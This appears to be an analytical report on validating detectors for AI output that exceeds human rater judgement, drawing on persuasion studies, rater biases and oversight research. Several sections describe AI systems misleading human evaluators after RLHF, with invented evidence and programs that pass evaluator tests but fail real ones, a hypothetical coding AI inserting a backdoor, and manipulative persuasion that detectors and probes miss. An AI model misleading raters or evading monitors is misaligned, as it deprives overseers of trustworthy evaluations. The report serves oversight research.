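# Validating detectors of AI output that exceeds human rater judgement

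## What the detector should catch and what it means to validate it

Human ratings shape much of the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers pay people to score outputs, train the next version towards the outputs that scored well, and collect more scores before deciding whether to release it. This works only as far as people can tell good output from bad. As models improve, some of their output may be better than the people scoring it can recognise, or may influence readers more than anyone notices. The scores then no longer measure what the developer wants to measure.

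One proposed remedy is an automatic detector that flags such output so that developers can hold it back, rewrite it or study it. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, outlined a similar idea, a cheap, narrow AI that checks a chatbot's messages for manipulation techniques. Any detector needs testing before people rely on it. The usual test compares its verdicts with human ones, which is awkward when unreliable human verdicts are the reason for building the detector.

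### One message and its rater

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a message arguing that the government should build high-speed rail between distant cities instead of expanding local transport, and the assistant writes three hundred words. The developer shows this output to a rater, a person whose job is to judge AI outputs, for example on how good, correct or convincing they are.

Rating forms for this kind of text tend to be short. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, used eight seven-point scales. Four measured the message's impact (whether it was persuasive, effective, convincing, compelling) and four measured qualities of the message itself (reasonable, logical, rational, true to life). The researchers averaged all eight into one score, which combines how persuasive a message is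 with how sound it is. Answers to the eight scales moved together closely, with an internal consistency of 0.91 out of a possible 1. The average score was 6 out of 7, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong messages.

A detector is a procedure that gives the same message a score of its own. It might be a classifier trained on examples, a second language model with written instructions, or a formula over the words. When the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the message, which means that the output may be stronger than raters can judge. To check the flags, a tester compares them with a reference standard, which is a set of labels or measurements that the tester takes as true for the purpose of the test. Validation means showing that a detector flags what its makers intend it to flag, with known error rates, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a detector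 that does well on English messages about transport may do badly on medical advice in Hindi.

### Two ways to exceed a rater's judgement

The rail message may claim that the new line would pay for itself in twenty years and cite an economic model for the figure. A rater with no training in transport economics cannot tell whether the figure is right or whether the model was built carefully. This is the quality case, in which the rater cannot tell whether the work is correct or good. Every rater presumably has a ceiling, a level of quality above which better and worse outputs look alike, and it differs from person to person. A transport economist may be able to judge a message that a crowd worker cannot, so output above one rater's ceiling can still be well within what people can write.

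In the persuasion case, the rater may understand every sentence and check every fact but still not know how strongly the text influences people, including herself. Part of this difficulty also applies to messages written by humans. A message's effect on a reader is the difference between what she believes after reading it and what she would have believed without it, and she experiences only one of the two. She can, however, report how convincing the message seemed, which is called perceived persuasiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) treats such ratings as a proxy and separates them from measured changes in belief, attitude or behaviour, because readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own opinion.

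An experimenter can recover the missing half of the comparison by using groups. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, assigned them at random to a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and asked again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral and non-political. The persuasive effect is then, in essence,

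*average agreement after the persuasive conversation − average agreement after the control conversation*,

with a statistical adjustment for where each person started. Elite competitive debaters came out at 8.3 points by this measure, and the AI systems at 13.9 points, pooled over the first two of the team's experiments. The number describes a population. It holds for the people in the experiment, at the time of the second rating, and says nothing certain about any one of them. Populations can differ a good deal, too. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran similar experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and participants in India differed from the others in how often they changed their minds or acted on 22 of 24 comparisons, although some of the topics also differed by country. So a label such as "highly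 persuasive" is incomplete until someone adds for whom. It is still the sort of thing that one can go out and measure.

The same method does not work for quality. Even if nine in ten readers come away believing that the rail line pays for itself in twenty years, the line may lose money. The reference standard has to come from a source that does not depend on the rater, such as a problem whose answer the tester knows and holds back, a program that runs or fails, a proof that a machine can check, or a forecast whose date has passed. For some work there may be no such source. In a comment under Davidson's post, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal works on philosophical topics, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true or false. Policy arguments can be checked only in part. An auditor can check the cost figure in the rail message, but there is no comparable check on whether a country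 should prefer fast trains to better buses.

The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues collected give little support for using one of these standards, persuasive effect, as a rough measure of the other, quality, on the theory that better arguments move people more. Across their human and AI conditions, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A tester who used belief change as the label for quality would therefore reward messages for being long and dense with claims, some of them false.

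### Written by AI, manipulative, or stronger than any human

People who talk about detecting dangerous AI text often have one of three targets in mind, and each target needs its own detector.

The most familiar target is authorship, meaning whether an AI wrote the text. Schools, publishers and review sites want to know this, and *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) studies detectors built for that purpose. But knowing that an AI wrote a text doesn't show how strong it is. According to Noels and colleagues, studies that compare AI and human messages most often find them about equally persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of their debaters, its effect matched that of debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). An authorship detector would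 be right to flag all of these AI messages, even though none was beyond what skilled people could do.

People also wrote strongly persuasive text before AI. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 24% of people agreed with a claim without reading anything about it, and 47% agreed after reading a propaganda article written by humans. An authorship detector should not flag that article, because humans wrote it.

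Manipulation concerns the means of influence. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's decision-making. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument. They doubt that there is always a clear line between the two, citing the selective use of true facts, which is probably common in rail campaigns. If an assistant ended the rail message with an invented deadline ("the vote is tonight"), that would plainly be manipulation, but it might fool nobody, and a human volunteer could write the same sentence to the same effect.

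In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI model that used more manipulative cues was not measurably more persuasive in conversations about public policy. They told one version of the model to use cues such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and gave another version only a hidden goal. At least one such cue appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less belief change, though this may reflect which participants provoked them. A detector that counted manipulative cues would have scored the two versions very differently, despite no detectable difference in their effect on people.

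Another target, and the one closest to this report's subject, is text stronger than any human would produce. For persuasion, the evidence that such text exists is recent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. These effects are averages over many conversations, so they show that the AI was stronger than the humans tested, but not whether any single message was. Such strength need not involve manipulation. An accurate, well-organised case that persuades more readers than any campaigner could would be rational persuasion by the definition above. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, but their conversations are not a clean example because the accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely from model to model.

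The least natural combination is a text that is stronger than any human would produce but that no AI wrote. It could arise in at least two ways. A campaign could test ten thousand human-written slogans on the public and keep the best, which no individual writer would have known to choose. Or a campaigner could put an AI's argument into her own words, leaving little in the wording for an authorship detector to find.

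Detecting persuasion is different from measuring how strong it is. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared how well automatic methods find persuasion in human and AI texts in six languages. Overtly persuasive AI text could be easier to spot than the human kind, while subtle AI persuasion consistently lowered detection performance. But a detector can recognise that the rail message is meant to persuade without measuring whether it will succeed. Exceeding one rater is also different from exceeding all humans. A specialist's report can be beyond what the crowd worker who scores it can judge, which is still a problem for a developer who relies on that crowd worker. Anyone building a detector has to decide which of these lines the threshold represents, because the reference standard depends on the choice.

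### Counting the errors

Once the target and the reference standard are fixed, the arithmetic of validation is simple. For example, a test might use 1,000 messages, 200 of which the detector should flag according to the reference standard. The numbers below are invented.

| | Should be flagged | Should not be flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Detector does not flag | 40 | 720 | 760 |
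| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of outputs that should be flagged and are: 160 of 200, or 80%. Some authors report the complement, the false-negative rate, here 20%. For the authorship detectors that Jabarian and Imas study, it is the share of AI-written texts that the detector takes for human.
- The false-positive rate is the share of outputs that should not be flagged but are: 80 of 800, or 10%.
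- The base rate is the share of all outputs that should be flagged: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that the detector rightly flagged: 160 of 240, or about 67%.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more messages, whether or not they contain the target, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise together. Either rate therefore means little without the other, since a detector that flags every message has a sensitivity of 100%. Precision also depends on the base rate, and drops when the target is rare.

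### The circularity

Every figure in that list depends on the top row of the table, which requires somebody to know which messages should be flagged. Normally people supply that knowledge. Testers of a spam filter, for example, can ask readers which emails are spam because readers can recognise it. A detector of output that exceeds rater judgement is meant for cases where raters can't tell what should be flagged, so a test that uses human ratings as the reference standard assumes an ability the raters lack.

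Suppose raters label the same 1,000 messages and recognise only half of the 200 strong ones, marking the other 100 as ordinary, but make no mistakes on the remaining 800. A tester then uses those labels to score two detectors. The first flags all 200 strong messages and nothing else. Against the raters' labels, it has a false-positive rate of 11% (100 of 900) and a precision of 50%, so it looks mediocre. The second reproduces the raters' verdicts, flagging only the 100 strong messages they recognised. It gets a perfect score even though it misses the other 100, which are the messages the detector was needed for.

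How serious this problem is depends on what the detector is meant to catch. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative cues in transcripts, and checked it against 5,401 crowd-worker annotations, as well as annotations by experts and their own team. That seems a reasonable standard for appeals to guilt, which a careful reader can point to in the text. Subtler manipulation is harder to validate this way, because annotators may also miss influence that works by going unnoticed.

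Human ratings are an even better standard when the target is human perception. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how readily language models accept misinformation, used an AI judge to accept or reject generated texts and compared its decisions with people's ratings of how trustworthy the texts seemed. Agreement was weak. When one accepted and one rejected text were picked at random, the accepted one had the higher human rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study rightly reported this as a limit on the judge, because people are the authority on how trustworthy a text seems to them. If the judge had been looking for text stronger than people can recognise, the same 59% could have come from a poor detector or from a good one that picked up what the raters had missed.

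## What human raters miss in strong AI output

Human raters make some errors at random and others in predictable directions. A developer can average out only the random errors by hiring more raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how large the random errors can be, even among trained people. Eighty raters scored the same 140 samples of spoken English from language learners. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For fluency, single-rater reliability was 0.37, meaning that a little over a third of the variation in one rater's scores reflected differences between speakers that the raters as a group agreed on.

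Averaging helps quickly. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*,

which comes to 0.75 for five of these raters and 0.98 for all eighty. But the formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If the same confident tone impresses all eighty, it raises the average too, and hiring another eighty will not help.

Researchers have found several biases that raters share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed AI answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), more detailed answers consistently affected whether people switched sides, how far their beliefs shifted and how much they thought the AI had influenced them. But excessive confidence made people less likely to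 switch. Raters can also mark AI text down. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers found the same argument less persuasive when its label credited an "AI expert" rather than a human expert.

### A ceiling on judgement

The rater ceiling is a separate problem from noise and bias, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that a rater's score follows the true quality of an output until quality reaches her ceiling, and then stops rising:

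*rating = the lower of (true quality, ceiling) + noise*.

Suppose a rater scores quality from 0 to 100 but has a ceiling of 70, so she perceives any better output as a 70. Each score also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If two outputs have true qualities of 50 and 60, she ranks them correctly about 76% of the time, and the average of 25 such raters almost always gets the order right. If the true qualities are 75 and 95, she scores both as 70 plus noise, so she ranks them correctly only half the time, even though the gap is twice as large. Averaging 2,500 raters with the same ceiling would do no better.

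Real ceilings are presumably less simple than the model's. The average rating of a mixed panel, for example, flattens gradually as quality passes each member's ceiling. Above the ceiling, ratings may even fall if raters mistake a correct but unfamiliar answer for an error. The model is still useful for seeing how bias and the ceiling interact. If the formula includes a bonus for style, an output below the ceiling can earn a higher rating through better work or a more impressive style, but above the ceiling only style can raise the rating.

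A ceiling is hard to find from ratings alone. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) collected graded human judgements of answers in six subject areas, with expert answers as the point of comparison. In an analysis of 28,520 ratings from 46 raters, the top eight models had average ratings so close that all 28 pairs were statistically equivalent to within 5 percentage points. This result could mean that the eight models are equally good at these tasks, that the raters were unable to see the remaining differences, or that the scale had no room for an answer better than the expert's.

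Experts judging work in their own field can often still see differences in quality between strong models. *EuroExec* (2026) used more than 4,000 hours of expert time to evaluate six leading models on 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. The experts found that the best model, Fable 5, met 61.9% of the items on their checklists, compared with 42.9% for GLM-5.2. Even under generous criteria for a solved question, the strongest models solved only about half, while human experts solved more than 90%. On this kind of work, current AI output seems to be within the range experts can judge, so a detector that flags output beyond that range should rarely flag anything.

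### Speech recognition and the choice of humans

Speech recognition engineers have already had to ask which humans a machine should match. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. On calls between strangers, the system got 5.8% of the words wrong and the transcribers 5.9%, so Microsoft claimed human parity.

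IBM researchers then commissioned new transcripts of the same recordings and reported a human error rate of 5.1% in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Microsoft had used its ordinary transcription service, in which a second person corrects the first person's transcript. IBM took the best result from three transcribers, after another person had checked their work. IBM's own system, at 5.5%, made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but more than IBM's. In August 2017 Microsoft reported a system that reached 5.1%. The date of human parity on these calls therefore shifts by about ten months depending on which company's transcribers are used as the baseline.

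The gap was wider on a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, where Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3% and IBM measured 6.8%. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0%, which was slightly better than people by Microsoft's measurement but far worse by IBM's.

Both companies could compare their transcribers with an accepted reference transcript, and so could see that one group had done better. A developer who asks raters whether a policy argument is sound usually has no such reference. If a detector's threshold is "better than raters can judge", its makers need to report who the raters were, how long they had and what help they were given, because each of these can change the level of output that raters are able to judge. For example, an AI assistant may help a rater find errors, but the rater may also come to trust it too much.

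### Training on approval

If style can raise ratings where quality cannot, training a model on ratings might teach it to give answers that only seem right. Wen and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train models on human ratings. In RLHF, developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to imitate the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from it.

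The team chose two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

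| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540), so reduced effort does not explain the result. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every evaluator-written test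 but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

Readers widely took *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and challenged that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training program had cut the passages in the reading task so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

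They then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

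Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human supervisors who have no time to read it. This is a fair description of some supervision, but the original paper mentioned neither feature and presented its setup as standard practice. The claim about what RLHF does by default therefore looks weak, at least for the reading task. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

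The critique does less to undermine the measurements of the raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and however the misleading arguments came about, raters who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to check approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Even before the training, their error rate was about 41–43% on a choice between two options, where guessing gives 50%. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and weak by today's standards, so an output did not need to be very good to get past these raters.

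Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had trained a similar one to spot flawed programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. Wen's probe did little better than chance on the outputs that had misled the evaluators. Chandna and colleagues' findings make it less clear how natural those outputs were, but the probe's failure is still a reason to doubt that a detector validated on deliberate deception will catch other misleading text.

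### Ratings of persuasiveness

There is also a gap between approval and results in persuasion. Campaign designers have long asked readers how convincing a draft message seems before paying to distribute it. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. After correcting for measurement error, they found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They took this as support for testing drafts this way.

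However, that correlation mostly reflects differences between people, and a campaign has to choose between messages. Suppose three readers of message A rate it 5, 6 and 7 out of 7 and afterwards support the rail line at 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. Three readers of message B rate it 4, 5 and 6 and support the line at 55, 65 and 75. Across the six readers the correlation is 0.66, because people who favour trains like both messages more. Yet A has the higher average rating and B produces the higher average support, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the wrong message.

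Comparisons between messages are much less encouraging than the correlation of 0.41. In 151 pairs of messages with data on both perceived and actual effectiveness, the message that people rated higher was the more effective one 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Expertise may not help much either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a test with 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. People who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were no better than members of the public at predicting which messages would work. Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about face masks. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and the academics and practitioners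 were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

The difference between two good messages may be especially hard to judge. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested four COVID-19 messages that readers had rated as more persuasive than a control message. In one experiment, all four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than seeing no message did. But across three experiments, none consistently beat a standard public health message. Readers could perhaps recognise a persuasive message, but their ratings did not identify one that reliably did better than the standard message.

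AI-written messages can also affect people's ratings more than their behaviour. According to Noels and colleagues, messages that an AI tailored to people's psychological profiles had smaller and less consistent effects on behaviour than on perceived persuasiveness. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered how much people trusted it, without consistently changing what they donated to charity. A detector trained to predict ratings could therefore flag a likeable chatbot that raises no extra money, or miss a dull message that changes behaviour. People in persuasion experiments also often fail to notice when the claims that persuade them are inaccurate.

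### Two percentiles from ChangeMyView

Two results seem to show how far raters underestimate AI persuasion. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests based on the forum. OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments its models had written to resemble those on the forum, and the ratings put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the live forum under anonymous accounts, without telling its users. According to Linch, this test also used GPT-4o, and the AI reached the 98th percentile.

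The two tests differ in too many ways for us to tell what caused the 20-point gap between their results. Raters may fail to see some of the AI's persuasiveness or, as Linch suggests, laboratory tests may not draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's contractors judged other people's debates, and nobody had to change their mind. In the Zurich trial, a reply succeeded if the person who had posted the opinion awarded it a "delta", the forum's token for changing someone's view. That person had also chosen to invite counterarguments, whereas a contractor was working through a list. The Zurich accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Such claims might make an argument much more persuasive.

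The percentiles also measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the chance that raters find an AI reply more persuasive than a human one. The Zurich figure ranks the AI's success rate among those of the forum's users. The two can differ widely for the same ability because individual replies vary more than writers' averages do. Suppose that writers' average strength has a standard deviation of 1 point, while the replies of any one writer, human or AI, have a standard deviation of 2. An AI whose replies beat randomly chosen human replies 78% of the time would then have a higher average than about 99% of the writers. With these invented numbers, the choice of statistic could explain the whole gap without any rater error. To test the raters, an experimenter would need to have contractors rate a set of replies, then measure other people's opinions before and after they read the same replies.

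### Scoring a detector against fallible raters

The earlier example of a test against raters' labels unrealistically assumed that the raters never marked an ordinary message as strong and that the good detector made no mistakes. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 outputs exceed what the raters can reliably judge. The raters recognise 60 of the 100, perhaps because something about them looks unusual, and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900 as strong. Their labels therefore contain 105 positives and 895 negatives.

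Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. Among the 105 outputs the raters marked, it flags on average 54 of the 60 genuine cases and 0.45 of the 45 mistaken ones. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 54.45 out of 105, or about 52%. Among the 895 outputs the raters left unmarked, it flags 36 of the 40 genuine cases and 8.55 of the other 855. Its apparent false-positive rate is therefore 44.55 out of 895, or about 5%, although most of these apparent false positives are genuine cases the raters missed.

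A copy of the raters again gets a perfect score, this time while missing 40 of the 100, and a flawless detector again does not:

| Detector | True sensitivity | True false-positive rate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 0% | 57% | 4% |
| Good, with errors independent of the raters' | 90% | 1% | 52% | 5% |
| Good, with errors that overlap the raters' | 90% | 1% | 66% | 3% |
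| Copy of the raters | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The third detector is as accurate as the second, finding 90 of the 100 genuine cases and raising 9 false alarms. But the raters also missed all 10 of the cases it misses, and they wrongly marked all 9 of the outputs that trigger its false alarms. This overlap makes its apparent sensitivity higher than that of the flawless detector. The same pattern is likely in practice, because developers often train detectors on human ratings, and a detector trained that way can learn the raters' mistakes.

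## What a flag could be used for and whether it would make AI safer

A flag changes nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Suppose the user who asked for the high-speed rail message works in a transport ministry and plans to send it to the minister, and a detector flags it on the way. The right response depends on who receives the flag and what else that person knows.

### Five responses to a flag

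The most obvious response to a flag is to hold the message until someone has reviewed it. Besides the score, the reviewer needs to know what triggered the detector, what decision the message bears on, and which of its claims she can check, such as the claim that the line pays for itself in twenty years. With the score alone, she would be reading the same text as the rater with much the same abilities. Holding messages works best where there is already a delay before anyone uses the output, as with policy advice, articles and code. In one of Davidson's examples, a coding AI tries to insert a backdoor into the server it runs on, a detector raises a flag, and the backdoor never goes in. In a live chat, holding every flagged reply would make the product tiresome because the user is waiting.

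A weaker model could instead restate the message, so that the minister gets the argument without the skilled delivery. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) suggested a browser extension that edits text and video to convey the same ideas with less charisma and rhetoric. This doesn't require anyone to know whether the message is right. However, the weaker model must understand the argument well enough to keep its content, which is doubtful for outputs whose quality exceeds human judgement. Simplifying a proof, for example, may make it invalid. The restatement may also keep much of the message's persuasive effect. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, persuasive impact was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims, and a faithful restatement would keep them all.

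Developers could also use flags during training. They can drop flagged answers from the training data or give them a lower reward, as Davidson proposed for manipulative techniques. Again, nobody has to know whether a particular answer is true. But training may then favour whatever the detector misses. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 answers win approval through persuasive tricks, and the detector recognises 16 of them, which the developer drops. If each round of training makes the other 4 one and a half times as common relative to everything else, then after ten rounds unrecognised tricks make up about 71% of all answers, and the detector's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to about 6%. This possible decline is a good reason to keep a second detector out of training and use it only for testing. Building the score also creates a risk, since anyone who reverses its sign has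 a reward for making models more persuasive.

A fourth option is to deliver the message with a warning, but a bare label gives the minister little help in deciding what to do. She could wait a day, ask for the case against the line or have an economist check the payback figure. If she merely trusts the message less, she may discount a sound argument as heavily as a bad one. General wariness may not protect people much either. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, described deception games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep information from any partner that was an AI. The AI systems were still better than humans at extracting it, according to the talk.

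Finally, a developer can record flags as evidence that a model is more capable than its tests showed. The people who need this information are the developer's safety staff and outside evaluators, and they need it as a rate. If a detector flags 1% of an old model's answers and 3% of a new model's answers to the same requests, the difference may be informative even if no single flag is. (It could also mean that the new model writes in a style that causes more false alarms, so somebody has to check a sample.)

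Such records could fill a gap left by automated tests of persuasion. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was only 0.25, and among the five frontier models it was zero. The rankings differed partly because some models refused some tasks. One test asked for paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it. In the paragraphs that did support the false claim, the model convinced a simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. A highly persuasive model can therefore score low on such a test, and flags from ordinary use might reveal its ability.

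Davidson would also treat some flags as evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A strong message alone would not be enough evidence. It would be suspicious if a model that had learned in training to avoid a manipulation technique started using it again after release, particularly if its messages all pushed in one direction.

### The safety argument

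The case that any of this makes AI safer rests on four premises:

1. Strong persuasion can corrupt the oversight of AI systems or the public's judgement.
2. It leaves a trace that a detector can find.
3. The flag arrives early enough for somebody to act.
4. The response does not depend on the judgement that the raters lack.

In 2021, Barnes set out the concern behind the first of these. She argued that persuasion is easy to train because a developer only has to ask people whether the model convinced them, whereas training a model to explain things correctly requires experts who can check the explanations. She estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations between a model and people earning $20 an hour. A developer might also produce a persuasive model by accident, since customers tend to reward an assistant for telling them what they want to hear. She worried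 that states and movements would use persuasive AI to lock in their ideologies, leading to stable authoritarianism or to isolated groups that can no longer cooperate.

Barnes also had serious doubts. People evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways to manipulate them. Deliberate attempts to develop extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects at best, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. People may also profess beliefs that they would never act on. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan over long horizons, and a 30% chance each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up".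 She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of standard alignment failure, although she guessed that about a quarter of those failure scenarios would involve large-scale persuasion.

Her doubt about short interactions looks weaker now that the AI systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested have outdone elite debaters in a single text conversation. But this is far from what she defined as highly competent persuasion, where about half of people still trust the AI over other sources for the next few days, even though they know it may be lying and can see that its evidence may be fake. It is also unclear how far laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life.

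The threat to oversight requires much less than that. Training goes wrong if raters approve bad answers slightly more often than good ones, and the raters in Wen's reading task were easy enough to mislead. The premise seems reasonably secure for AI training and more speculative for society as a whole.

### When persuasive AI helps the judge

Persuasion can also improve oversight. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote the stories in their arguments, and a tool checked the quotations against the text. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

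The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge model preferred. They did this without using the correct answers, yet the judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. If a developer had flagged and suppressed the strongest arguments in this experiment, the judges would probably have done worse.

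A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a debater of skill *s* adds *s* to the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) when arguing for the true answer, but only 0.7*s* when arguing for the false one, because good evidence for it is harder to find. The net push towards the truth is

*s − 0.7s = 0.3s*.

In a debate, raising both sides' skill *s* from 2 to 4 raises an initially undecided judge's confidence in the true answer from 65% to 77%. If a single adviser argues for the false answer with no opponent, the same increase in skill raises her confidence in the false answer from 80% to 94%. Greater skill helps in the debate because truth has an advantage there and both debaters are equally skilled.

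Later results were more modest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

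So a flag on a strong argument means something different when an equally strong opponent is about to answer it. Most AI output has no such opponent. The minister reading the rail message is like a judge with one adviser, and asking a second AI for the opposite case would be a sensible response to the flag. It would not help if both AIs deceived her, a worry Davidson raises about debate between very capable models.

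### Whether strength leaves a trace

The detector also works only if the influence leaves signs it can find. Obvious manipulation leaves signs in the text, but in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, more of those signs did not mean more persuasion. The number of claims in a conversation is easier to connect with its effect, but it is a crude measure, since a good encyclopaedia article would also score highly. Some influence leaves no signs in the text. Davidson credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the example of an AI that undermines a group by tactically saying nothing good about it, even though every message it writes may be accurate and polite. There may still be signs inside the model, and *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), the journal version of the review by Jones and Bergen, includes monitoring a model's hidden states among the proposed defences. Wen's failed probe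 suggests that those signs may not be easy to read.

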